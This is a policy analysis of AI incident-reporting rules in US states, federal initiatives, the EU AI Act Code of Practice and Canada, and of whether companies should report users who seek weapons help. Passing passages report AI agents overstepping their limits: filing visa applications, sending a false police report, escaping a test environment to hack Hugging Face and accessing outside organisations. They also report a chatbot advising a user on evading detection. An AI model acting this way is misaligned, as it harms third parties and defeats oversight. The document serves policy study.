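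A company can also take on reporting duties voluntarily. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them for breaking it. If a developer promised in its framework to tell the government about serious weapons-related failures, the state could enforce that promise, but the law does not require developers to make it.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay an independent auditor each year to check their safety frameworks and related disclosures. The framework has to cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor might notice if the company wasn't looking for them. But the audit would use the same definition of an incident, which excludes near misses.

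### What Washington demands

The United States has no broad rule that makes AI developers disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities before they cause concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer of 16 September 2026 published by CNA. A pending federal bill would require reports of some dangerous behaviour.

General laws written for other purposes cover some AI incidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This could cover the theft of a listed company's model weights, but the test is whether the theft matters to investors, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, including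 by hiding known weaknesses. None of these rules clearly requires a company to tell anyone that its model gave one user instructions for a weapon.

The United States briefly had a mandatory reporting system for frontier models, but it covered what a model could do before release rather than incidents. In January 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring certain developers to submit safety test results and other key details before releasing their models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). President Biden's executive order on AI imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*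 (2026).

The new demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced on Truth Social on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the group, and its other leaders include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). A few days earlier, six large technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. CBS News mentions no promise in the accord to report incidents to the government.

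The Force issued its statement after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had been interacting with government websites. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Anadolu account of an Axios report, says the model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public State Department form in August and another in May. The department processed none of them. A Claude model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The Force said that notifying those affected and repairing the damage was a critical national-security duty. It added that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs and expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

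The statement has no clear legal basis. Neither UA.News nor RMF24 mentions a statute that supports it, and both note that the Force named no penalties. A task force cannot create an enforceable duty for private companies by announcing one. It would need either a contract with the company or a power that Congress had already granted, as the Commerce Department claimed to have in 2024. For now, the statement is best understood as a strong political demand.

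Companies may comply anyway, because ignoring the Force would mean ignoring officials with considerable powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can investigate developers under consumer-protection law, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. But this pressure works unevenly. It sets no deadline and doesn't define which events are serious enough to report, and a future administration could drop it without repealing anything.

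It is also unclear whether the demand covers weapons misuse. The incidents that prompted it involved a model acting on government and police systems, and the accounts of the statement do not mention CBRN weapons. The term "security incident" could include a safeguard failure that gave a user dangerous instructions, but it probably does not include a request that the model refused.

The White House AI task force has not yet issued a rule that defines a reportable incident and sets a reporting form and deadline. Scott Kupor, its vice chair, told CNBC on 12 October that developers must test their products before release and notify the government when problems arise (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He said the group was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself, and raised the possibility of outside audits. He pointed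 to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as a way to hold developers accountable.

If the federal government adopted a formal system, it could replace much of the states' reporting. California and Illinois would let a developer meet the state's incident rules by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, once the state approves it. New York would too, but PolicyRisk notes that the developer would still have to send New York's office the same reports. A weak federal statement with no definitions would presumably not qualify.

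### Should near misses count?

A near miss is an event that could have contributed to an attack but didn't, such as a filter failure that gave someone usable instructions they never followed. The main argument for reporting near misses is that mass-casualty attacks are very rare. If developers report only harm, an authority may receive no reports for years, and the first will come after an attack that the system was meant to help prevent. Near misses are more common and can show which safeguards fail and how.

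Aviation has faced the same problem. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported this way. The comparison is imperfect because pilots rarely have an adversary trying to cause a crash, whereas publicizing a flaw in an AI system could help the next attacker.

Companies can also learn from one another's near misses. Anthropic voluntarily warned other laboratories about the platform it had banned. If the law required such warnings, they would not depend on a company's willingness to share embarrassing news.

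New York's legislature originally passed something close to a near-miss rule. Developers would have had 72 hours to report harm that had already happened or an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Examples included theft of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a frontier model (National Law Review). Stolen weights or a serious failure of a biology filter would have been much easier to bring within this definition than within the amended one, which is close to California's.

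That earlier text also shows how a near-miss rule could flood an authority with reports. If "unauthorised use" meant any breach of a company's terms, it could include every banned account. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 involved weapons, Anthropic alone would file 11,400 reports in six months, or about 63 a day. An emergency-management office or a financial regulator would struggle to find the few that mattered, and companies would learn to fill in the form without much thought.

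Most of these reports would concern refusals, which show that a safeguard worked. Totals published every few months would show the government trends in such requests without overwhelming it with individual notices. Separate reports make more sense when the safeguard fails. Only some of the users in the *Journal*'s investigation are known to have received dangerous answers, so the number of reports should be manageable if developers file one for each flaw, regardless of how many people exploited it.

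Deciding what counts as a failure would take judgement, since an accurate answer is not always useful to someone building a weapon. A company might argue that almost nothing its model said went beyond public sources, or it might report everything to be safe. The rule would need a test that reviewers can apply quickly, perhaps whether a qualified expert thinks the answer would have helped someone carry out a step towards a weapon. Experts will sometimes disagree, but company staff already make this kind of judgement when they decide whether to ban a user.

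The danger that a report leaks is harder to dismiss. A precise account of how someone got past a biology filter could help an attacker until the company fixes the flaw, and perhaps afterwards if other models share it. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests, reasoning that disclosure could threaten public safety. But the state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It must "strongly consider" the risks first, which leaves officials considerable discretion.

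SB 53 also protects some reports better than others. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports about a company's internal use of its models to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois has the same provision. Neither law requires this for reports of incidents involving the public, though most attempts to get help with a weapon would fall in that category. A near-miss rule for weapons should extend the restriction to those reports. It could also keep the first notice short, as the existing forms do, and require that technical details go separately to specialists equipped to protect them.

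A duty to report what a company discovers may also discourage it from looking. Developers that monitor their users closely would find more failures, file more reports and look less safe than competitors that monitored less. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act gives a developer immunity from lawsuits for what it reports, so lawyers may advise staff to investigate less or write less down. Protecting developers from liability for prompt and honest reports would reduce the fear of lawsuits, but the law would need to require a minimum level of monitoring to make careless companies start looking.

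These objections justify keeping a near-miss rule narrow, but not waiting for 50 casualties. A workable rule would cover confirmed thefts of frontier-model weights and confirmed failures in which a model gave substantial help towards a CBRN weapon, whether or not anyone used it. Of the four cases, the developer would have to report the theft and the usable answer as well as the attack, but still not the user whom the model refused.

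## What does the European Union require?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware behind them from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely through the EU. They cover misuse in biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear contexts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The proposed EU Biotech Act would separately deal with synthetic DNA.

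The Act states these duties in general terms. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains in detail how developers can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, and Meta has refused. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act but can show that it complies by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has announced stricter checks on companies that do not sign, according to *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats.

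The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the chapter (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

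The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period.

### How the Code handles weapons risk

The Code gives developers some freedom to decide which systemic risks their models pose, but every signatory must assess four named risks, including the risk that a model could enable CBRN attacks or accidents. A model might do this by making it significantly easier for malicious people to get started, or by significantly increasing the harm they could do. The Code sets no minimum number of casualties. The developer then writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

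Next, the developer sets risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than any its model has reached. The developer must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest one reached so far. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds already resemble such tiers. The Code leaves the wording of the tiers to each company.

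The developer must then evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include sets of questions, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and human uplift studies like Active Site's trial. Testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker to draw out the model's abilities, and they must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also test whether the safeguards can be bypassed. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

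The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes far longer, so most evidence about new models will probably come from written or simulated tasks, which are a weaker guide to how much a model would help a beginner.

The developer uses the test results to estimate how likely and severe the harm could be, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails. If the risk is too high, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer makes this decision itself, and the Code does not require the Commission's approval before release.

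Finally, the developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain:

- the reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine them;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
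- a description of the safeguards and their limits.

The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The public sees at most a summary, without details that could weaken the safeguards.

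Developers also have to monitor their models after release. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that this can include analysing how people use a model, and that the findings can inform the risk assessment. The Office also restricted "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge its model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. Companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. Otherwise, a developer could justify weak biology filters by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

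### Which incidents count

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. The table gives the Code's deadlines for the first report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
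| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed, even indirectly, is enough to require a report. After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must explain which of the model's outputs contributed and which safeguards failed. The US state laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger, but the Code has only a general commitment to report "without undue delay". A developer could therefore take ten days to report a chemical attack that killed hundreds of people but left infrastructure intact.

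The four cases used to test the US state laws have different outcomes under the Code. **If the model refuses a request for help with a weapon,** the developer has no incident to report, because nobody has been harmed. This would apply to much of what Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 about scientists using disguised accounts. The other cases it described involved no known injury either, so the EU's rules would not have required Anthropic to report the disclosed cases as serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, responded to the disclosure by calling for global rules, according to Axadle's *Global AI Rules Urged After Claude Bioweapon Research*.

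**If the model gives usable help but nobody is hurt,** the event could be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Developers have no deadline for reporting near misses, but they must take them into account when they identify risks. If a near miss materially undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must also update its Model Report and share it with the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update.

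The authorities could therefore learn of a serious failure of a biology filter before anyone is injured, which the state laws do not ensure. But the developer judges whether its original case still holds, and the Code sets no deadline for the update beyond a "reasonable" time. When the developer reports a serious incident, it must also include any related patterns of near misses it has found, but by then the harm has happened.

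A signatory has five days to report the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. A single death in an attack is also enough to require a report, so the signatory does not need to wait for investigators to count more than 50 victims. The rule would cover a man who poisoned his parents, if a chatbot's answers contributed.

These results are less certain for companies that have not signed the Code. The Act defines serious incidents by harm to people, critical infrastructure, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and does not list theft of a model. Even the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*. The European Commission drafted guidance on serious incidents in September 2025 (*Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*), but the draft covers AI systems in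 high-risk uses and expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the report was required. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the duty is disputed even for a completed break-in, a developer could easily argue that it doesn't cover a dangerous answer that nobody used.

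### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks. In extreme cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

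The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. It reports that the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and their training data. Arab48 reports instead that the replies from more than 30 companies concern safety and security, and that Chinese companies also received requests.

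It is also unclear how binding the requests were. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the AI Office sent them on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mondaq says a company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, as distinct from a general-purpose model, but can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Article 101 of the Act makes failure to comply with a request grounds for a fine, so ignoring one would be risky whatever its title.

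In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control and raised the possibility of a recall, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Virkkunen discussed requests that the AI Office had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, says they concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. The requests may be some of the August ones, since they covered the same topics.

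Requests like these can lead to a formal investigation, but they do not mean that a company broke the law. Companies' answers about outside evaluation and monitoring could show how they handle biological risk, although the incidents behind the October reports were cyberattacks.

The AI Office needs its own tests, and people who can interpret them, to check developers' claims about weapons. It is building secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and a panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that it had joined a group the Office had hired to study how AI might widen access to CBRN weapons, and that it would develop the biological evaluations. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

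### Can the AI Office judge what it receives?

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues that the current rules leave the AI Office without the information it needs to judge biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, makes three criticisms.

First, the Office cannot easily compare results from different companies, because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. One company might report how much a model improves novices' success in a laboratory, and another how many virology questions it answers correctly. An official could not tell from these figures which model was more dangerous. Similarly, Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that incident reports can show where earlier evaluations went wrong only if regulators in different countries can interpret both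 the reports and the evaluations.

GovAI also finds that evaluations focus on the version of a model that ordinary customers use, and cover trusted access less consistently. Under trusted access, a company gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run such programmes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). How well a filter works for the public reveals little about the risk from a scientist whose account bypasses it. In June, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* had proposed that companies report on the safeguards for each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model.

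The third criticism is that the AI Office has little information about how companies monitor for biological risks before and after release, who learns of any they find, and how the companies respond. If the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of GPT-5 is right, a regulator that saw only OpenAI's final risk rating would not have known about the problems employees were still finding.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and groups its priorities into five areas. It says developers can follow some of them under the current Code, while others depend on further action by the AI Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code. The table compares the five priorities with the Code's text. The last column is an inference from that text, not GovAI's own classification.

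| GovAI's priority | What the Code already requires | What would probably have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access | A description of each version of the model, with differences in safeguards and risks | New guidance |
| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release | Monitoring after release; deadlines for serious incidents | New guidance; a revised Code for any near-miss deadline |
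| Report how well safeguards work against biological misuse | Tests of safeguards under attack, with the results | New guidance on what to report |
| Tie each capability threshold to a named response | A high-level description of the safeguards for each tier | A revised Code, to require specific responses |
| Report biological uplift in a standard format | All relevant results, in no set format | A voluntary template; a revised Code to make it a commitment |

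The Commission has already clarified one commitment in the Code without rewriting it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the Commission published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company must manage systemic risk and turns part of it into a checklist. A similar document on biological evaluations could address much of GovAI's first two criticisms. A new deadline would be harder to introduce this way, because guidance should not add commitments that signatories never accepted.

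GovAI has a stake in the outcome. It belongs to the same group as SecureBio, which the AI Office is paying for technical help with CBRN risk, and more demanding evaluation rules could create more such work. This does not undermine its main criticisms, because anyone can check them against the Code, which requires companies to report their results but sets no common measure of uplift.

### The case for leaving developers discretion

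Developers have reasons to resist a more detailed rulebook, since each further requirement could add to two existing problems with the Code. When Meta refused to sign it, the company's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainty and said that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Latham & Watkins also warns that the Code's compliance and audit rules may conflict with how companies already assign responsibility.

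Uniform safeguards can also obstruct legitimate biological research. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told the Irish Times that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make a vaccine or an antidote. If regulators tied a fixed response to a broad threshold, a developer might have to block researchers whom a more precise filter would let through. The Code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly limiting useful medical abilities.

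A standard test written into the Code could also stay in force long after it went out of date. Developers might train their models to do well on a known test without making them safer. A requirement to use state-of-the-art methods avoids some of these problems, because the standard rises as the methods improve.

Detailed reports on biological tests could also contain dangerous material, particularly if they include samples of a model's output. The Code allows developers to withhold parts of a Model Report from the AI Office only when national-security law requires it. The Office can specify a secure channel for delivery, but a collection of such reports from every major developer would be an attractive target for theft.

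These arguments are stronger for letting developers choose their tests and safeguards than for letting them choose how to present the results. Developers could keep their own methods and still report the same few facts: who took part in a test, what participants could use without AI, how often they succeeded with and without it, and how uncertain the result was. Active Site published all of these for its trial without revealing how to make a weapon.

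## Should companies have to report users who seek help with weapons?

None of the incident-reporting rules in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a developer to tell the police about users merely because they ask for help with a weapon. US law imposes no general duty to do so either, so each company sets its own standard. There is a strong case for a legal duty to report users whom trained staff have reviewed and believe to be seeking a CBRN weapon. A duty to report everyone an automated filter flags would be a mistake, because nearly all of them would be innocent.

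### When companies call the police

OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others. It says staff first assess each case against structured criteria, with help from mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. It also says it may refer a user to the police even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

Google and Anthropic word their policies to allow them to disclose user information, without committing them to report anyone. Google's policy on government requests says that it may give an agency information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to disclose data when it considers this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Neither wording requires the danger to be imminent.

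OpenAI's statement sounds firmer, but it also describes a practice the company can change. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) notes that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate they plan to harm others. Twenty-one US prosecutors asked AI companies in December 2026 to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental-health crisis teams.

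Asking whether an attack is imminent works better for shootings than for biological weapons. Someone with a gun may be able to attack the same day, but someone learning to grow a virus may be months from having anything to release, if he ever gets that far. He may have stopped asking a chatbot for help by the time the risk is imminent. For weapons that take a long time to build, companies should consider how serious and credible the plan is, even if an attack is not close.

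The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what providers of communication services may hand to the government, but it makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure cannot wait. Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. If it does, a company might not be able to use this exception to report a slow weapons project, so a new reporting duty should include its own exception to the Act.

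### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misusing it "in furtherance of violent activities", but had not told the police.

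An automated system had flagged messages in which she described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, The Decoder reports. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that the company had not found credible and imminent planning in what it could see at the time. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the account if it were discovered today.

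OpenAI would thus make the opposite decision on the same messages less than a year later because it changed its policy. No one outside the company had a say in either version of the policy.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and shared it with them. Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. By banning her without reporting her, OpenAI let her know it was watching and left the police unaware of her.

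Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, alleging negligence, aiding and abetting the shooting, and a defective product. The province claims that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The cybersecurity expert Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, cautions against assuming this. The government that filed the suit has since lost an election, and its outgoing attorney general has urged the incoming premier to continue the case, according to HeadTopics' *BC Attorney General Condemns ChatGPT Role in Tumbler Ridge Tragedy*.

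### What Canada proposed

Canadian privacy law allows but does not require companies to disclose personal information to the authorities if they believe there is a risk of significant harm. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

Canada's government introduced a bill on social media and chatbots in June (Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)), but it would not require companies to report users. Companies would have to describe their protocols for reporting serious risks to the police and disclose how often they make such reports, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. A new Digital Safety Commission would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill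 C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as a duty to publish policies and statistics in place of a duty to act.

The bill does require a chatbot service to act when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. It must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. A counsellor might help a distraught teenager, but the duty would not apply to someone who asks how to make a toxin without saying why. Even when a user states an intention to kill, no one would have to tell the police.

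Other parts of the bill address weapons only indirectly. Chatbot operators would have to reduce the risk that their service communicates terrorist content, which includes offering someone skills or expertise for an act of terrorism. This could cover weapons instructions, but only for attacks with a political, religious or ideological purpose. The bill defines a chatbot as a system that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, so a specialised scientific model might not be covered.

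Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences. The bill was still before Parliament in late September. DLA Piper expects that even if the bill passes quickly, its provisions could take years to come into force, because so much depends on later regulations.

### Arguments over a duty to report

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, internet-law scholar Geist (2026) would rather companies disclose more about their policies than report more users. He fears that low reporting thresholds would expose users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch them more closely. He told BetaKit that few people would want Google to monitor emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with chatbots. Disclosure would let outsiders criticise a reporting threshold before a tragedy,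 but it would not have obliged OpenAI to call the police in June 2025.

US courts already impose a duty to warn on some professionals. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who has good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, such as warning them or the police. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, the law scholar Lior (2026) finds the argument for applying this rule to AI companies appealing, partly because they owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients. But she notes that violence is hard to predict even for clinicians, and moderators are not clinicians. A chatbot may also have hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's dozens of patients.

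The therapist's duty would also fit mass-casualty weapons poorly because it protects an identifiable person, and someone planning to release a pathogen in a crowd may have no particular victim in mind. A statute could avoid this problem by basing the duty to report on the type of weapon, whoever the intended victims are.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, supports a law requiring serious online threats to be reported. Under its proposal, experts would screen worrying content first to reduce police visits to innocent people. The article concedes that such a law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where a credible threat of imminent harm is not necessarily clear.

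US politicians have proposed other approaches. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran) describes a bill that would make developers of designated models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, including CBRN threats, to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. The announcement mentions no duty to report individual users. Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The threat of prosecution would give companies a reason to report more people but no criteria for deciding whom to report.

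### Three existing duties

Laws in other fields already require private companies to report suspected crimes. Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code requires online services to report child sexual abuse material. The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to file suspicious activity reports. EU Regulation 2019/1148 requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors, which are ordinary chemicals that people can use to make explosives.

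| | Child sexual abuse material (US) | Suspicious bank activity (US) | Explosives precursors (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect, generally for transactions of $5,000 or more | Reasonable grounds to suspect that a buyer intends to make explosives illegally |
| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible | 30 days after detection, or 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect | 24 hours after deciding that a transaction is suspicious |
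| Recipient | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police | FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau | A national contact point |
| Safe harbour | Protection from most claims, except for misconduct such as malice or recklessness | Protection from civil liability for making the report | No general immunity in the Regulation |
| How long companies keep records | One year | Five years | 18 months for records of certain sales |
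| Volume | 20.5 million reports in 2024 | About 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023, from all financial institutions | National counts; there appears to be no regular EU-wide total |

The duty to report child abuse material works at a large scale partly because the material is itself illegal and software can match many images to ones that investigators have already identified. A question about a toxin is usually legal, and a toxicologist and a poisoner might phrase it identically. Congress also made reporting mandatory for apparent offences but optional for offences that someone seems to be planning, and most reports about weapons would fall into the second category.

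A weapons law could still require companies to report apparent offences, since attempting to develop a biological weapon is already a federal crime. A company would not have to prove that a user had committed the crime before reporting it, just as an online service does not have to prove that someone is guilty of distributing illegal images.

Banks must report mere suspicions and risk penalties if they don't, so they have good reason to report when in doubt. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The group had an interest in lighter rules, and a report can help investigators who never contact the bank. Even so, the figures suggest that a low threshold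 can produce a lot of paperwork.

The EU's rule that sellers must report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors is the closest parallel to a weapons reporting duty for AI companies. Precursors have many innocent uses, so the seller has to judge the customer's behaviour. Warning signs include a buyer who is vague about the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to prove their identity. But buying a chemical is a physical step beyond asking a question. Shops also get far fewer suspicious buyers than a popular chatbot gets questions about chemistry.

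### How many innocent people would a duty expose?

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in ten million, or 120 people, intends to build a weapon. A classifier that flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 119 of the 120, along with 1.2 million innocent users. Only about one flagged user in 10,000 would be a real case.

These numbers are illustrative, but any search for something very rare has the same problem. When almost everyone is innocent, false alarms far outnumber real cases even if the error rate is small.

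Human review can greatly reduce the number of innocent people reported. If reviewers recognised 90% of the real cases and wrongly passed on 1% of the false alarms, the police would receive 107 real cases and the names of 12,000 innocent people. At ten minutes a case, the reviews would take about 200,000 hours, or more than 100 people working full time for a year.

A narrower trigger would reduce both the work and the mistakes. A company could flag only users who seek a specific dangerous capability and also show some sign of wanting to hurt people. Suppose this trigger catches 70% of the real cases and wrongly flags one innocent user in a million. The table compares the results, assuming the same reviewers.

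| Method | Real cases reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are real | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad classifier alone | 119 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Broad classifier and human review | 107 | 12,000 | 1 in 113 | 13 |
| Narrow trigger alone | 84 | 1,200 | 1 in 15 | 36 |
| Narrow trigger and human review | 76 | 12 | 6 in 7 | 44 |

With the narrow trigger and human review, police could investigate every report, but the company would miss more than a third of the people with real intent. It would probably miss most of the trained scientists among them, because their requests can pass for ordinary research. A duty to report users would therefore work best against people with little skill, and society would have to rely on other controls to stop the experts.

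The results also depend heavily on how many users have real intent. If only one in 100 million does, the narrow trigger with review would produce about eight correct reports and 12 mistaken ones. The police could still handle 20 reports, but most of the people they visited would be innocent.

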